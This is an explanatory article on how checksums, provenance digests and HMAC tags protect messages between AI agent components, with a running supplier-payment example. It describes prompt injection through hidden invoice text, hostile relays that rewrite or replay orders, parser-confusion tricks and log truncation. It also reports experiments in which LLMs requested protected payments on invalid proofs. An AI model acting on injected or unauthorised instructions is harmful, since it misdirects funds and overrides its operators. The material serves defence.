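# What integrity checks, provenance digests and keyed tags each establish between AI components

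## The message, the receiver and the ways a message can go wrong

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), a program trained to read and write text, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six cyber agencies from five countries, lists the usual parts as the LLM, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Any part that sends or receives messages counts as a component, whether it is a model, a tool, a memory store or an ordinary program. A component that receives a message has to act on it or refuse. Engineers attach short computed values to messages to help the receiver decide. These values are easy to confuse because they look like a few dozen random characters.

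*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common layout in which an orchestrator agent reads the user's request and writes a brief for each subagent, and a merger combines the subagents' proposals into one action, such as a payment schedule or an access grant. Designers split systems this way so that each agent works with a shorter text and its owners can specialise, audit or replace it without changing the rest. However, the user's requirements then pass through several model-written messages before they constrain the action, and any of those messages can omit or alter a requirement.

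Messages between models also carry a risk that messages between ordinary programs mostly avoid. A payment program reads a number from a field marked "amount", and unless there is a bug, nothing in that field changes what the program does next. An LLM takes in its designer's instructions, the user's request and the results of its tools as one run of text, and a sentence from any of them can steer what it writes. Attackers exploit this by hiding commands in emails, documents and web pages, a technique called prompt injection. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer on Schneier on Security, counts it among failures of integrity. Prompt injection also works between components. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance on a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, warns that one agent's output may act as a prompt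 on the next agent in the chain, which can then leak data or take unauthorised steps.

### A payment order in a queue

For example, a company might pay its suppliers through three components. A reader model opens each invoice and extracts the supplier and the amount. A planner model compares the extract with the company's rules and writes a payment order. A payment component, an ordinary program with access to the bank account, carries out the order. Messages between the components pass through a queue, a service that stores each one until its receiver collects it.

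The planner's order is a small record:

```
message:      M2
body:         pay 120 dollars to supplier S17
sender:       planner
parents:      M1
attachments:  (none yet)
```

M1 is the reader's extract, "invoice from supplier S17, 120 dollars", and its own parent is the invoice file. Real protocols use similar records. According to the NSA, an MCP message usually holds a role, the content and an optional tool or context.

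Every field in M2 is only text, so anyone who can write to the queue can enter "planner" as the sender or list M1 as a parent of an unrelated order. Evidence goes in the attachments field, which can hold an integrity check, a provenance digest or a keyed tag.

### What the receiver needs to know

Before the payment component moves any money, there are six things to ask about M2.

1. Are these the recorded bytes? The text that comes out of the queue should match a reference copy or value from when the planner wrote it.
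2. What did the message come from? Some invoice, some extract and some sequence of steps should lie behind the 120 dollars.
3. Who produced it? It may be the planner's work, or the work of something else that used the planner's name.
4. Is it new, and is it meant for this receiver? A genuine order from March pays the supplier twice if it turns up again in April, and an order meant for a test system should not touch the real account.
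5. Is it true? The company may or may not owe supplier S17 120 dollars.
6. Is the action allowed? Even a correct order may exceed what the planner has authority to spend.

Some current guidance already separates a few of these. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* treats the sender's identity and the sameness of the content as separate properties. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* repeats a software consultancy's list in which authentication, authorisation and data integrity are separate entries. Neither list includes whether the message is true. *PCM* (2026) starts from that gap, which leaves every receiving agent having to ask: "should I believe what this message says happened?" It proposes messages that carry log records in support of their claims.

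*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works through a case close to the running example. An employee claims a 100-dollar reimbursement, and the authoritative record shows no approval. A relay can deliver a signed approval without having the right to sign one. If the company's rule requires signatures from two of three designated signers, an adversary can assemble a valid proof only by controlling at least two of them. Even then, no money moves until an agent requests the payment and the payment tool accepts the proof. The tool checks that the signatures refer to this claim and this action, that they fall within a time window, and that enough of the designated signers made them. It does not check the expense itself, so a proof can be fresh while the business fact it mentions is out of date or was never true.

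Experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that language models do not by themselves keep the question "who produced it?" separate from "is it true?". The researchers built pairs of cases with identical visible text, in which a hidden state made the claim true in one and false in the other, so no model could have told the two cases apart. When the text presented the source as authenticated and acting under delegated authority, a Claude model chose the protected action on false claims 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points more often, and a Nemotron model 33.3 to 37.5 points more often. On true claims the rates rose by about as much. The increases measure how far the answer to the first question affects the answer to the second. The cue combined identity with authority, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the increases.

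The same researchers tested permission by giving models cases with invalid proofs. Nemotron and Llama models still requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, respectively. A fixed program at the tool blocked every request, as expected, because all it does is reject invalid proofs. The models' request rates are a good reason to make the payment component in the running example ordinary code.

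### Accident, hostile relay, compromised sender

A message can go wrong without an attacker. In the standard text encoding, the characters "1" and "9" differ by a single bit, so one flipped bit in storage can turn 120 dollars into 920. In 2023 a corrupted database file led the US Federal Aviation Administration to halt all departing flights, which Schneier on Security classifies as a storage integrity failure. Language models can also change a message by accident. The planner may turn the instruction "pay 120 dollars once the goods arrive" into M2, dropping the condition. Chen and colleagues call this "loss". They cite Li and Wang, who measured the attenuation of policy facts on a finance benchmark at 0% in a single model loop and 85% in an orchestrator-and-subagent design.

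A relay, such as the queue, is any component that carries a message without being its author or final reader. A hostile relay can rewrite M2 so that it names supplier S71. It can also deliver M2 twice (replay) or deliver a different valid order in its place (substitution). The joint guidance warns that malicious actors could "alter, replay, or spoof messages between agentic components". Researchers call rewriting a message in this way an agent-in-the-middle attack. Chen and colleagues scripted one for their experiments, using a relay that turned a requirement into advice, relaxed a threshold, dropped an exception or deleted the requirement.

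Companies already encrypt their connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure web pages. TLS detects changes to bytes on their way between two machines, but its protection ends where the connection ends. AWS points out that the receiver cannot detect changes made to a message while it waits in a queue. *MIRROR* (2026), which describes a defence that uses several routes for one message, makes a similar point about any intermediary at which a TLS connection terminates.

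A compromised sender is a component whose behaviour an adversary controls, whether or not the adversary also has its key. An adversary may be able to gain that control without breaking into the planner's server, just by adding a line of white text to a white invoice: "supplier S17 now collects through S71". The reader extracts the line and the planner builds its order on it, so M2 already names the wrong payee when the planner sends it. The payee stays wrong even if every later relay passes M2 on unchanged. The joint guidance describes a more serious case, in which an attacker compromises a low-risk tool inside a procurement agent's workflow, inherits the agent's excessive privileges, and modifies contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Other agents have come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs, and the audit logs look legitimate.

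The literature mostly treats the hostile relay and the compromised sender as different problems. *MIRROR* addresses untrusted intermediaries and states that it does not protect against a compromised agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) separates impersonation and tampering in transit from messages that a compromised agent sends. Attacks are harder for the receiver to distinguish from accidents, because a planner that an attacker has tricked can send exactly the same bytes as one that has misread an invoice. *PCM* stresses that a false claim, once one agent accepts it, becomes a premise for every agent after it.

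### Guidance on agent messages in 2026

Security bodies have only recently taken up messages between agents. In December 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced a list of the ten main risks from OWASP, a community that publishes software security guidance. One of the ten is "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication", illustrated by spoofed messages that misdirect whole clusters of agents. The US cyber agency CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. It recommends cryptographic signing for authorised commands, integrity checks on task definitions, and messages that include integrity and freshness checks by default.

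The protocols lag behind on message integrity. The NSA found in May 2026 that MCP relies on encryption of the connection and does not itself handle message integrity, and it advised developers to add signatures, expiry times and protection against replay. Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for messages between agents, lets an agent sign the card that describes it, but Chen and colleagues note that its specification defines no integrity fields for the messages. The US standards institute NIST is preparing security controls for multi-agent systems, but on 20 October 2026 its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed multi-agent systems as a proposed use case. The title reflects an executive order that had just replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying,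 and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and counted 3.9 on attacks for every one on defence.

AWS and the joint guidance disagree somewhat about how much protection is enough. AWS considers connection security typically sufficient for direct messages inside one trust zone, and adds signatures when a message crosses a boundary or has to stay checkable after delivery. The joint guidance recommends more protection, but mostly in single-line recommendations that don't specify which of the receiver's questions each measure would answer. It recommends mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity, "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a sender cannot later deny sending a message. TLS does not provide this, because it leaves the receiver with no proof to show a third party afterwards.

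### Hash functions and keys

A hash function turns a message of any length into a value of fixed length, its digest. The common function SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same digest, and a small change to the input gives a very different one. A cryptographic hash function should have three properties:

- Preimage resistance: given only a digest, nobody can feasibly find a message that produces it.
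- Second-preimage resistance: given M2, nobody can feasibly find a different message with the same digest as M2.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different messages that share a digest, even with a free choice of both.

Collision resistance is the most demanding of these properties. For a digest of *n* bits, trial and error takes about 2^*n* attempts to find a preimage or a second preimage, but only about 2^(*n*/2) to find a collision, because *k* messages form *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs and any pair might match. Finding a SHA-256 collision this way would still take around 2^128 attempts, far too many to be feasible. Collision resistance matters whenever an adversary writes the messages. With a weak function, an attacker could prepare an order for 120 dollars and another for 12,000 with the same digest, get the small one approved, and then substitute the large one.

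Even with a preimage-resistant hash, a bare digest does not keep a short message like M2 secret. If the company has 100 suppliers and orders run from 1 to 10,000 whole dollars, only a million orders of M2's form exist. A laptop can hash them all in seconds and find the one that matches the digest.

A secret key is a long random value that its holders keep secret. When the planner and the payment component share one, either can compute whatever the other can compute with it. A key pair consists of two related values. One holder keeps the private key and signs with it, and anyone may have the public key and use it to check the signatures. According to Rutgers University course notes, recovering the private key from the public one must be computationally infeasible, and an attacker can generate a key pair as easily as anyone else. A public key carries no name, so the payment component has to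 learn from a reliable source which one belongs to the planner.

The verifier is whatever runs the check, which in the running example is the payment component. The verifier needs the message, the attached value, and the right key or reference value. On the sending side, a sensible design keeps the key away from the language model, since text in a model's prompt can end up in its output. Chen and colleagues had ordinary code do the signing and checked every request to the models to confirm that the key never appeared in a prompt. In such a system, an adversary can influence what the planner writes without holding the planner's key.

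## Integrity checks: what a matching checksum or digest shows

The first question about M2 was whether the bytes that come out of the queue are the recorded ones. In an integrity check, the payment component recomputes a short value from the bytes it has and compares it with a reference value from when the planner wrote the message. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026), a paper about saved machine-learning models, expresses this check for a file *A* and a hash function *H*. The reference is *d* = *H*(*A*). The receiver computes *d′* = *H*(*A′*) for a candidate file *A′*, and if *d′* differs from *d*, the bytes differ too.

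A matching checksum or digest shows only that the bytes agree with the reference value. How useful a match is depends on how hard it is to find other bytes that also match, and on where the reference value came from. Computing and comparing these values doesn't require a secret, so anyone who can run the check can also produce a reference value for their own bytes.

### A CRC is a remainder

The cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is the usual checksum in networks and storage. It treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed divisor and keeps the remainder. The division uses XOR where ordinary long division uses subtraction. XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same, so nothing carries from one column to the next.

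Take only the first digit of the amount in M2, the character "1", which is 00110001 in the standard text encoding. For a 4-bit CRC with the divisor 10011, the sender appends four zeros, then repeatedly XORs the divisor in under the leftmost remaining 1:

```
001100010000    message, then four zeros
  10011
000101110000
   10011
000001000000
     10011
000000001100    remainder 1100
```

The sender attaches 1100, and the receiver repeats the division and compares.

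An error can also be written as a string of bits, with a 1 in every position that flipped. The CRC misses an error only if the divisor divides that string exactly. A burst is an error whose flipped bits all fall within a short stretch of the message. An *n*-bit CRC detects every burst of up to *n* bits if its divisor begins and ends in 1. Apart from trailing zeros, such a burst is a number of at most *n* bits, which is too short to be a multiple of a divisor with *n* + 1 bits. The single flipped bit that turns 120 dollars into 920 is a burst of length one, so a CRC always catches it.

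A CRC's guarantee is only statistical when bytes are scrambled at random. An *n*-bit remainder has 2^*n* possible values, so a random corruption produces the expected one about once in 2^*n* times. The toy CRC above would miss one such corruption in 16, and a 32-bit CRC misses about one in 4.3 billion.

### Changing the amount and repairing the checksum

None of this helps against a hostile relay. A relay that can read M2 can write a new order and compute its CRC from scratch, exactly as the planner would. CRCs have a further weakness, which lets a relay repair the checksum without reading the message at all. For messages of equal length,

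```
crc(m XOR d) = crc(m) XOR crc(d) XOR crc(0)
```

where *d* marks the bits to flip and 0 is an all-zero message of the same length. With plain division crc(0) is zero and drops out. Many standard CRCs, including the common CRC-32, also mix a fixed pattern into the calculation, and the last term cancels the surplus copy of it.

Suppose the relay changes the digit "1" to "9", which is 00111001. Only one bit differs, so *d* is 00001000, and dividing it as above gives crc(*d*) = 1011. The relay flips that bit in the message and XORs 1011 into the attached checksum, which changes it from 1100 to 0111. To do this, the relay needs only the difference between the old text and the new one. Dividing 00111001 directly also gives 0111, so the receiver finds a valid checksum on the altered digit.

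This weakness broke Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), the original encryption scheme for Wi-Fi. A WEP sender attached a CRC-32 to each message and encrypted both by XORing them with a keystream, a long run of pseudorandom bits generated from a secret key and a public number that accompanied each packet. With this kind of encryption, flipping a bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the decrypted text. Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner (2001), in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, showed that an attacker could therefore edit a packet in flight:

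```
intercepted:  (m, crc(m)) XOR keystream
XOR in:       (d, crc(d) XOR crc(0))
result:       (m XOR d, crc(m XOR d)) XOR keystream
```

Their paper leaves out the crc(0) term, which the attacker can compute as easily as the rest. An attacker could also change a packet's destination address, and compensate for a second, simpler checksum in its header, so that the Wi-Fi access point would decrypt the packet and forward it to the attacker's machine.

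A stronger hash function would have stopped this blind editing, but attackers could still have forged packets. An attacker who learns the full text of one packet can XOR it with the encrypted version to recover the keystream, then use that keystream to encrypt any new message of the same length with a correct checksum. WEP receivers would accept the forged packet because they had to allow repeated initialization vectors, the public numbers sent with each packet. Borisov and colleagues point out that this attack works against any check without a key, and recommend a keyed tag such as HMAC instead.

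### Silent corruption in AI hardware

A checksum is still the right tool when the only threat is faulty hardware, because it takes little compute and its guarantees fit the way hardware fails. Such faults recur in the training of large models. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines silent data corruption as a symptom of hardware faults in which a processor gives wrong results and the hardware raises no alarm. According to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026), Google reported disruptions from this cause about every one to two weeks while training its Gemini models, and Meta reported six incidents in a 54-day run.

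Memory chips in data centres store extra bits for error correction. The usual kind repairs one flipped bit and detects two, but is unreliable when three or more flip. It also cannot detect errors that arise during a calculation or on an unprotected connection. Altenbernd and colleagues studied the effects of such errors by flipping chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training small models on a single GPU. As a stress test, they did this far more often than real hardware fails. In a model with 60 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), only flips in the exponent of a number, the part that sets its size, visibly worsened the results or produced values that were not numbers. But the parameters drifted away from those of a fault-free run in every case, including the many in which the usual measure of training progress looked normal.

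One proposal, attributed to Elsen and colleagues, is to train several replicas of a model deterministically and compare checksums of their parameters. The replicas should hold identical parameters, so a bit flip in one replica's memory shows up as a mismatch. The comparison does not detect an error in calculating an update, because the replicas pool their updates before applying them and so all apply the same wrong update.

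The same problem arises in any system that computes its check too late. *A 40 Gbit/s FPGA-based RoCEv2 transport for detector readout* (2026) describes a data link that keeps sent packets in memory in case it has to resend them. The network adds a CRC to every outgoing packet, so if the memory returns corrupted bytes, the CRC covers those bytes and the receiver finds a match. The designers therefore store another CRC with each record in memory and check it before resending anything.

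Engineers can also put checksums inside the calculation. To check a matrix product, they add an extra row to the first matrix holding the sum of each column. After the multiplication, the extra row of the product should equal the column sums of the other rows. With floating-point numbers, rounding means the two rarely match exactly, so the check needs a tolerance. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) notes that a looser tolerance misses more faults, while a tighter one raises more false alarms. Its method works on models whose numbers have been reduced to integers, where the arithmetic is exact and the check needs no tolerance, although a fault in the checking step can still cause a false alarm.

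It is not clear how far the row-sum trick helps with training. It does not carry over easily to the non-linear steps of a model, and Altenbernd and colleagues cite a study on faulty production machines in which it mostly failed, apparently because the faults lay outside the multiplication units. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead recomputes one sensitive part of the model, monitors another quantity for unusual values and rescales the updates. On two small models, this kept training close to a fault-free run and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

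### Cryptographic digests and the route of the reference

A cryptographic digest prevents the relay from using simple arithmetic to make an altered order match. If the payment component holds the correct SHA-256 digest of M2, then to get supplier S71 paid, a relay has to find a different order with the same digest, which second-preimage resistance makes infeasible.

However, if the digest travels through the queue next to the message, the relay can write a new order, hash it and replace both. The check then succeeds, however strong the hash function is, because the new digest matches the new order. A protected route for the reference digest prevents this, for example a record that the planner can write to and the queue cannot. The relay can still delay or discard M2, but it cannot pass off another order as M2. Gao and Clark (2026), in *Same Data, Different Bytes*, build this protection into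 a system in which AI agents exchange datasets. The receiving agent compares its copy with an identifier from the data owner's record, because an intermediary could have replaced both the copy and any identifier that came with it. If the record is unavailable, the agent should report that it cannot verify the data. Similarly, if a company accepts only files whose digests are on an approved list, the protection depends on who can edit the list.

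Dhekne tested these limits in working code with Modelstamp, a small Python library. When a developer saves a model, the library writes a second file, the manifest, which contains the model file's size and SHA-256 digest, a description of the model and the versions of the relevant software. The developer can also add an HMAC, a keyed tag over the manifest, using a key shared with whoever will load the model. The library runs all checks before loading the model, because files in common Python formats can execute code as soon as a program opens them.

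The tests put an adversary through eight scenarios:

| What the adversary did | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Changed the model file and left the manifest alone | Rejected: digest mismatch |
| Replaced the model file and its untagged manifest together | Accepted |
| Edited the digest in an untagged manifest | Rejected: digest mismatch |
| Edited the model's description in an untagged manifest | Accepted |
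| Replaced a tagged pair with an untagged pair | Rejected: tag missing |
| Replaced the pair and tagged it with an untrusted key | Rejected: invalid tag |
| Replaced the pair and tagged it with the shared key | Accepted |
| Put back an older pair with a valid tag | Accepted |

Dhekne had predicted all eight outcomes from the design, including the four acceptances. The edited description is perhaps the easiest acceptance to overlook. The digest covers the model file but not the manifest, so without a tag anyone can change the manifest's description of the model. M2 would have the same weakness if the planner hashed only the body of the order, because a relay could then rewrite the sender field without invalidating the digest. Since the same person wrote the library and the tests, the eight correct predictions show that the code works as designed. The paper stresses that they are not a detection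 rate for real attacks.

Hashing time grows with the size of the file, because the library has to read every byte. The median time was 0.032 seconds for 10 MiB, 0.326 seconds for 100 MiB and 3.334 seconds for 1 GiB, or a little over 300 MiB per second. If that rate held, a 100-gigabyte model would take about five minutes, which is tolerable when a server starts up but far too long for every request. Messages like M2 are so short that the time to hash them hardly matters.

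### One order, several encodings

Digests are sensitive to differences that nobody cares about. MCP and A2A both use JSON, a text format for structured data, and JSON allows many spellings of the same content:

```
{"supplier": "S17", "amount": 120}
{"amount":120.0,"supplier":"S17"}
```

Both lines order the same payment, but their SHA-256 digests are completely different. Any program that parses a message and writes it out again can change its text in this way, and so can a language model that copies the message.

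The remedy is a canonical encoding, a rule that gives each message exactly one byte string. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020) defines the best-known one for JSON, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS). It sorts the fields by name, removes optional spaces and writes each number in one fixed way, so both lines above become `{"amount":120,"supplier":"S17"}`. Sender and receiver hash this form, and the message itself can be sent in any equivalent form. *AEX* (2026), a protocol for attesting the responses of language-model services, uses JCS in this way. It places the attestation in an extra field of the response and removes that field before hashing, because the attestation cannot cover itself.

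Gao and Clark gave six AI models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, copies of 36 small datasets and asked them to check each copy against the owner's record before using it. The existing checksum ignored field order and spaces, but it changed when 34 was written as 34.0. With that checksum, the agents accepted and correctly used only 28.5% of the copies that differed only in how the same content was written. With an identifier based on JCS and a standard form for accented characters, they did so in 98.8% of trials, and Claude Opus 5.5's rate rose from zero to 94.4%. The benefit was mostly fewer false alarms, since the share of copies with altered content that the agents rejected on good evidence rose only from 93.8% to 97.4%.

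With canonical encoding, a match instead shows that the message has the same content as the reference under a particular set of rules. Those rules may discard something that matters. In this experiment they treat 21.5 and 21.500 as identical, although a laboratory might use the extra zeros to record how precisely it measured. Large numbers are more dangerous because JCS writes numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which cannot represent 9007199254740993, so a careless program rounds it to 9007199254740992. Two different amounts then have the same canonical bytes and digest, without any weakness in SHA-256. Gao and Clark guard against this by parsing the canonical form again and rejecting the message if any number has changed. *PCM* rejects integers that large from the start.

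An adversary can also exploit the lack of a canonical form. Git, a version control system, names each recorded change by a hash of its bytes, including any signature. Some signature formats allow several valid encodings of the same signature. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (2026) explains that this makes hashes unreliable names for signed objects. An adversary can re-encode the signature on a change so that it stays valid but the change gets a new hash, and a block list containing only the old hash will no longer block the change. The paper advises putting data into canonical form before using hashes to block, pin or deduplicate it.

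### Same bytes, different readings

The check runs on bytes, but the payment component acts on what its parser makes of them. Suppose a compromised planner writes this order:

```
{"amount":120,"supplier":"S17","amount":12000}
```

The JSON standard discourages repeated field names but does not define how parsers should handle them. Some parsers keep the first value, some keep the last and others reject the message. Two components can therefore both find that a message matches its digest, yet read different amounts from it. The component that enforces the company's spending limit might read 120 dollars and approve, and the payment component might then read 12,000 dollars and pay.

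A bug in the official MCP library for the Go programming language shows that this is a practical concern. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, versions before 1.3.1 ignored letter case in field names and so treated "Method" as "method", although the underlying standard requires exact names. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27896* (2026) adds that the library also treated the archaic letter "ſ" as an "s". A security filter that looked for the exact name could have let a message through as harmless, and the library would then have acted on the misspelt field.

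*PCM* lists more disagreements, which its developers found while testing a protocol whose verdicts depend on parsing. The number 1e400 is too large for standard floating-point formats, so one JSON parser reads it as infinity and another reports an error. Some software reads the first part of the address `0127.0.0.1` as base 8 because of its leading zero and connects to 87.0.0.1, while the macOS resolver reads the address as 127.0.0.1. In `http://a.example\@b.example/`, a browser finds the host a.example and a generic parser finds b.example. In each case, a verifier could confirm a fact about one host or number while another program used a different one.

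The protocol relies on a field only if it has a simple form that all known readers interpret alike. A host name outside that form leaves the claim unproven, while a number outside the permitted range or a repeated field name makes the whole message invalid. In their first full test, two separately written verifiers disagreed on 5 of 879 messages, all of which contained numbers like 1e400. After the developers tightened the rule for numbers, the verifiers agreed on all 926 messages in the final set. This is good evidence that these two programs agree, but a third might disagree with them in a way nobody has listed yet. A component that both checks a message and acts on it can avoid much of the problem by parsing the message once and using only the parsed values from then on.

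### Truth, safety, origin and novelty

The order may be wrong even if the payment component receives M2's digest by a protected route, the digest matches, and every parser interprets the order the same way. If hidden text in the invoice led the planner to write S71, the planner hashed an order to pay S71, and the match shows that this is the order the planner wrote.

A match also does not make a file safe to use. Dhekne assumes that the model was trustworthy when the developer saved it, and a model that was already malicious then passes every later check. Even a good model can behave differently when the software around it changes, although its digest stays the same. Modelstamp therefore records software versions separately. In 14 tests it reported relevant changes, such as an update of the scikit-learn library from 1.5.1 to 1.5.2, and reported nothing when six unrelated packages changed.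 A reported change is a reason to test the model again, though the model may well work as before with the new version.

The digest also doesn't show who computed it. The planner, the queue and a stranger all get the same 256 bits from the same order, so a component can learn about the sender only from the route by which the reference arrived. Nor does the digest show when the order was made. If the company owes $120 to supplier S17 in March and again in April, and the orders contain no date or serial number, their digests are identical. A payment component that accepts any matching order is vulnerable to replay, but if it refuses every digest it has seen before, it will never pay the April order.

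## Provenance digests: what a hashed record of origins shows

The second thing to ask about M2 was what it came from. Its parents field names M1, but that field is only text. A provenance digest makes the field harder to abuse by hashing the order together with the digests of its parents. For record *i* with *k* parents,

```
d_i = H(content_i, step_i, d_p1, ..., d_pk)
```

where step_i describes how a component made the record, and d_p1 to d_pk are the parents' own digests. Records that enter from outside the system have no parents. The fields need a canonical encoding that marks where each one ends. If a program merely ran them together, content ending in "12" before a step called "0-check" would hash the same as content ending in "120" before a step called "-check".

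In the running example, a full record also lists the company's payment rules as a parent of M2. Real SHA-256 digests have 64 hexadecimal characters, but four made-up ones are enough here:

```
invoice 4f1a ---> M1 77be ---> M2 e350
                                 ^
rules 9c02 ----------------------+
```

Suppose that someone later edits the stored invoice to show 920 dollars and recomputes every digest:

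| Record | Step | Parents | Old digest | New digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | receive file | none | 4f1a | b81d |
| Rules | load rules | none | 9c02 | 9c02 |
| M1 | extract supplier and amount | invoice | 77be | 2a6f |
| M2 | write order | M1, rules | e350 | c094 |

M1 and M2 get new digests even though their text is unchanged, because each hash includes the digests of the parents. The rules keep their digest because they do not descend from the invoice. A payment component that kept e350 will therefore detect the edit. If the editor changes only the invoice and leaves the other records unchanged, the mismatch appears at M1, which still lists 4f1a as its parent.

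If the payment component received e350 by a protected route and the recomputed digest matches, it can conclude that the digest ties M2 to exactly these named parents and that nobody has since altered a parent or a parent's parent. But the record may differ from what the planner actually used. The planner may have used other material too, or may not have used M1.

*Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) uses a variant of this construction to replay the work of AI agents. Its library gives each model or tool call an identifier by hashing the parent's identifier, the kind of step, the attempt number and the input. It hashes the result separately, so it can compute the identifier before the step runs and check for a stored result. Including the ancestry matters because a call like "get the account balance" has the same arguments before and after a payment, but a different answer. In tests, a cache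 keyed only on the arguments reused results across different histories 930 times. Pollard's strict replay located all 150 changes of history and never repeated an outside call.

### Chains and trees

In the simplest history, each record's only parent is the one before it. This is a hash chain. Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, uses one for the log in which a robot records changes to its model of the world, such as a jar moving from a counter into a cabinet:

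```
h_i = SHA256(version, i, h_(i-1), update_i)
```

Li corrupted 412 records in the logs of 103 simulated runs of a humanoid robot, and verification detected every corruption. The logs were 1.72% larger than plain ones. Verifying a chain of 500 updates took about 0.14 seconds. Writing the updates took 52 seconds because the prototype rechecks the whole chain before each addition.

Chains are awkward when a receiver cares about only one record. To confirm that the first of a million records belongs to a chain with a known final digest, the receiver has to recompute every later link. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the resulting digests in pairs, and so on up to a single root:

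```
                  root
            /              \
        h1234              h5678
       /     \            /     \
     h12     h34        h56     h78
    /  \    /  \       /  \    /  \
   h1  h2  h3  h4     h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Anyone who holds the root can check that record 3 is in the tree by using an inclusion proof, which here consists of the three digests h4, h12 and h5678. The receiver hashes record 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, then combines that with h5678 and compares the result with the root. A proof contains about log2(*n*) digests for a tree of *n* records, so a proof in a tree of a million records needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

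*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) keeps an agent's memory entries in a log of this kind. Deleting an entry leaves the original in place and adds a marker that records the deletion. Producing a proof took 16 microseconds with 16 entries and 299 microseconds with 256. The height of the tree only doubles between those sizes, so the 18-fold rise suggests that the code rehashes most of the log for each proof. Storing the intermediate digests would avoid this.

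An inclusion proof depends on the receiver having the right root. It also cannot reveal that a record is missing from the log.

### False histories with valid digests

Suppose M2 names S71 because the planner read an email with a request to send supplier S17's money to S71. The planner lists M1 and the rules as parents and leaves out the email. Every digest is correct, because the hash covers the list as the planner wrote it.

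A record can omit parents without any dishonesty. Syed and Silaghi let the developer choose which calls to record, and their guarantee doesn't cover omitted inputs. When they deliberately recorded only model calls, the record lacked 120 tool events, and when they recorded only tool calls, it lacked 240 model events. The application behaved the same in both cases. A separate program revealed the gaps by counting the calls from outside.

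The planner could also cite a real but unrelated parent, such as an invoice from another supplier that is in the log with a matching digest and an inclusion proof. Software can easily check that a parent exists. Li's validator, for example, rejects any fact about the world that cites a missing observation, but it would accept one that cites an existing observation of the wrong object. To catch an irrelevant parent, the payment component has to open it and compare it with the order. This is simple for a supplier and an amount, but much harder if the parent is a forty-page contract and the order depends on how the planner interpreted it.

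Finally, the step may never have happened. If step_i reads "compared with delivery note, quantities agree", the hash covers those words whether or not anything made the comparison. If the step is a fixed program, a verifier can rerun it on the recorded parents and check whether the output matches. Rerunning a model to test a claimed origin is less straightforward.

### Rebuilt and shortened histories

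An adversary who can write to the entire store can change the invoice without leaving a mismatch. They recompute M1 and M2 and store b81d, 2a6f and c094, as in the right-hand column of the table, so the new history is consistent throughout. Li acknowledges this about the robot logs and concludes that detecting a complete replacement requires a trusted final digest, a signature or a checkpoint kept elsewhere.

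Cutting a history short is even easier, because the first ten records of a valid 16-record chain are themselves a valid chain. If the eleventh record cancelled the order, the shortened history shows the order as still standing. Li's basic fault test covered nine kinds of damage, none of which removed records from the end.

A secret key prevents outsiders from rebuilding a chain. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, study agents that work unattended through many rounds and carry memory from one round to the next. They protect that memory with HMAC in place of the plain hash:

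```
h_j = HMAC_k(j, entry_j, h_(j-1))
```

They prove that if nobody without the key can forge a tag, the system will detect any inserted, altered or reordered entry in this log the next time it loads the memory, except with negligible probability. The proof uses the first position *j* where the tampered log differs from the original. All earlier tags match, so the key holder never tagged the input to HMAC at position *j*. A tag that passes the check there must therefore be a forgery, which contradicts the assumption.

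This argument doesn't work for a log that stops early, because every remaining entry and tag is genuine and there is no first difference. Wu and colleagues therefore add checkpoints, which are authenticated records of the log's digest, its length and some safety counters. A log that is shorter than a checkpoint's recorded length fails verification. The lemma assumes that nobody can remove checkpoints, because an adversary who could delete the newest checkpoint along with the newest entries would leave a shorter log that matches an older checkpoint. Entries written after the last checkpoint aren't protected against truncation either, but the system writes a checkpoint every round, so this gap lasts at most one round.

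The key also doesn't restrain its holder, who can rebuild the whole log with valid tags. An outside copy of the final digest covers that case and needs no key. Pollard computes such a digest, which Syed and Silaghi call a rolling seal, by going through the recorded steps in a fixed order:

```
z_i = H(i, identifier_i, parent_i, kind_i, result digest_i, z_(i-1))
```

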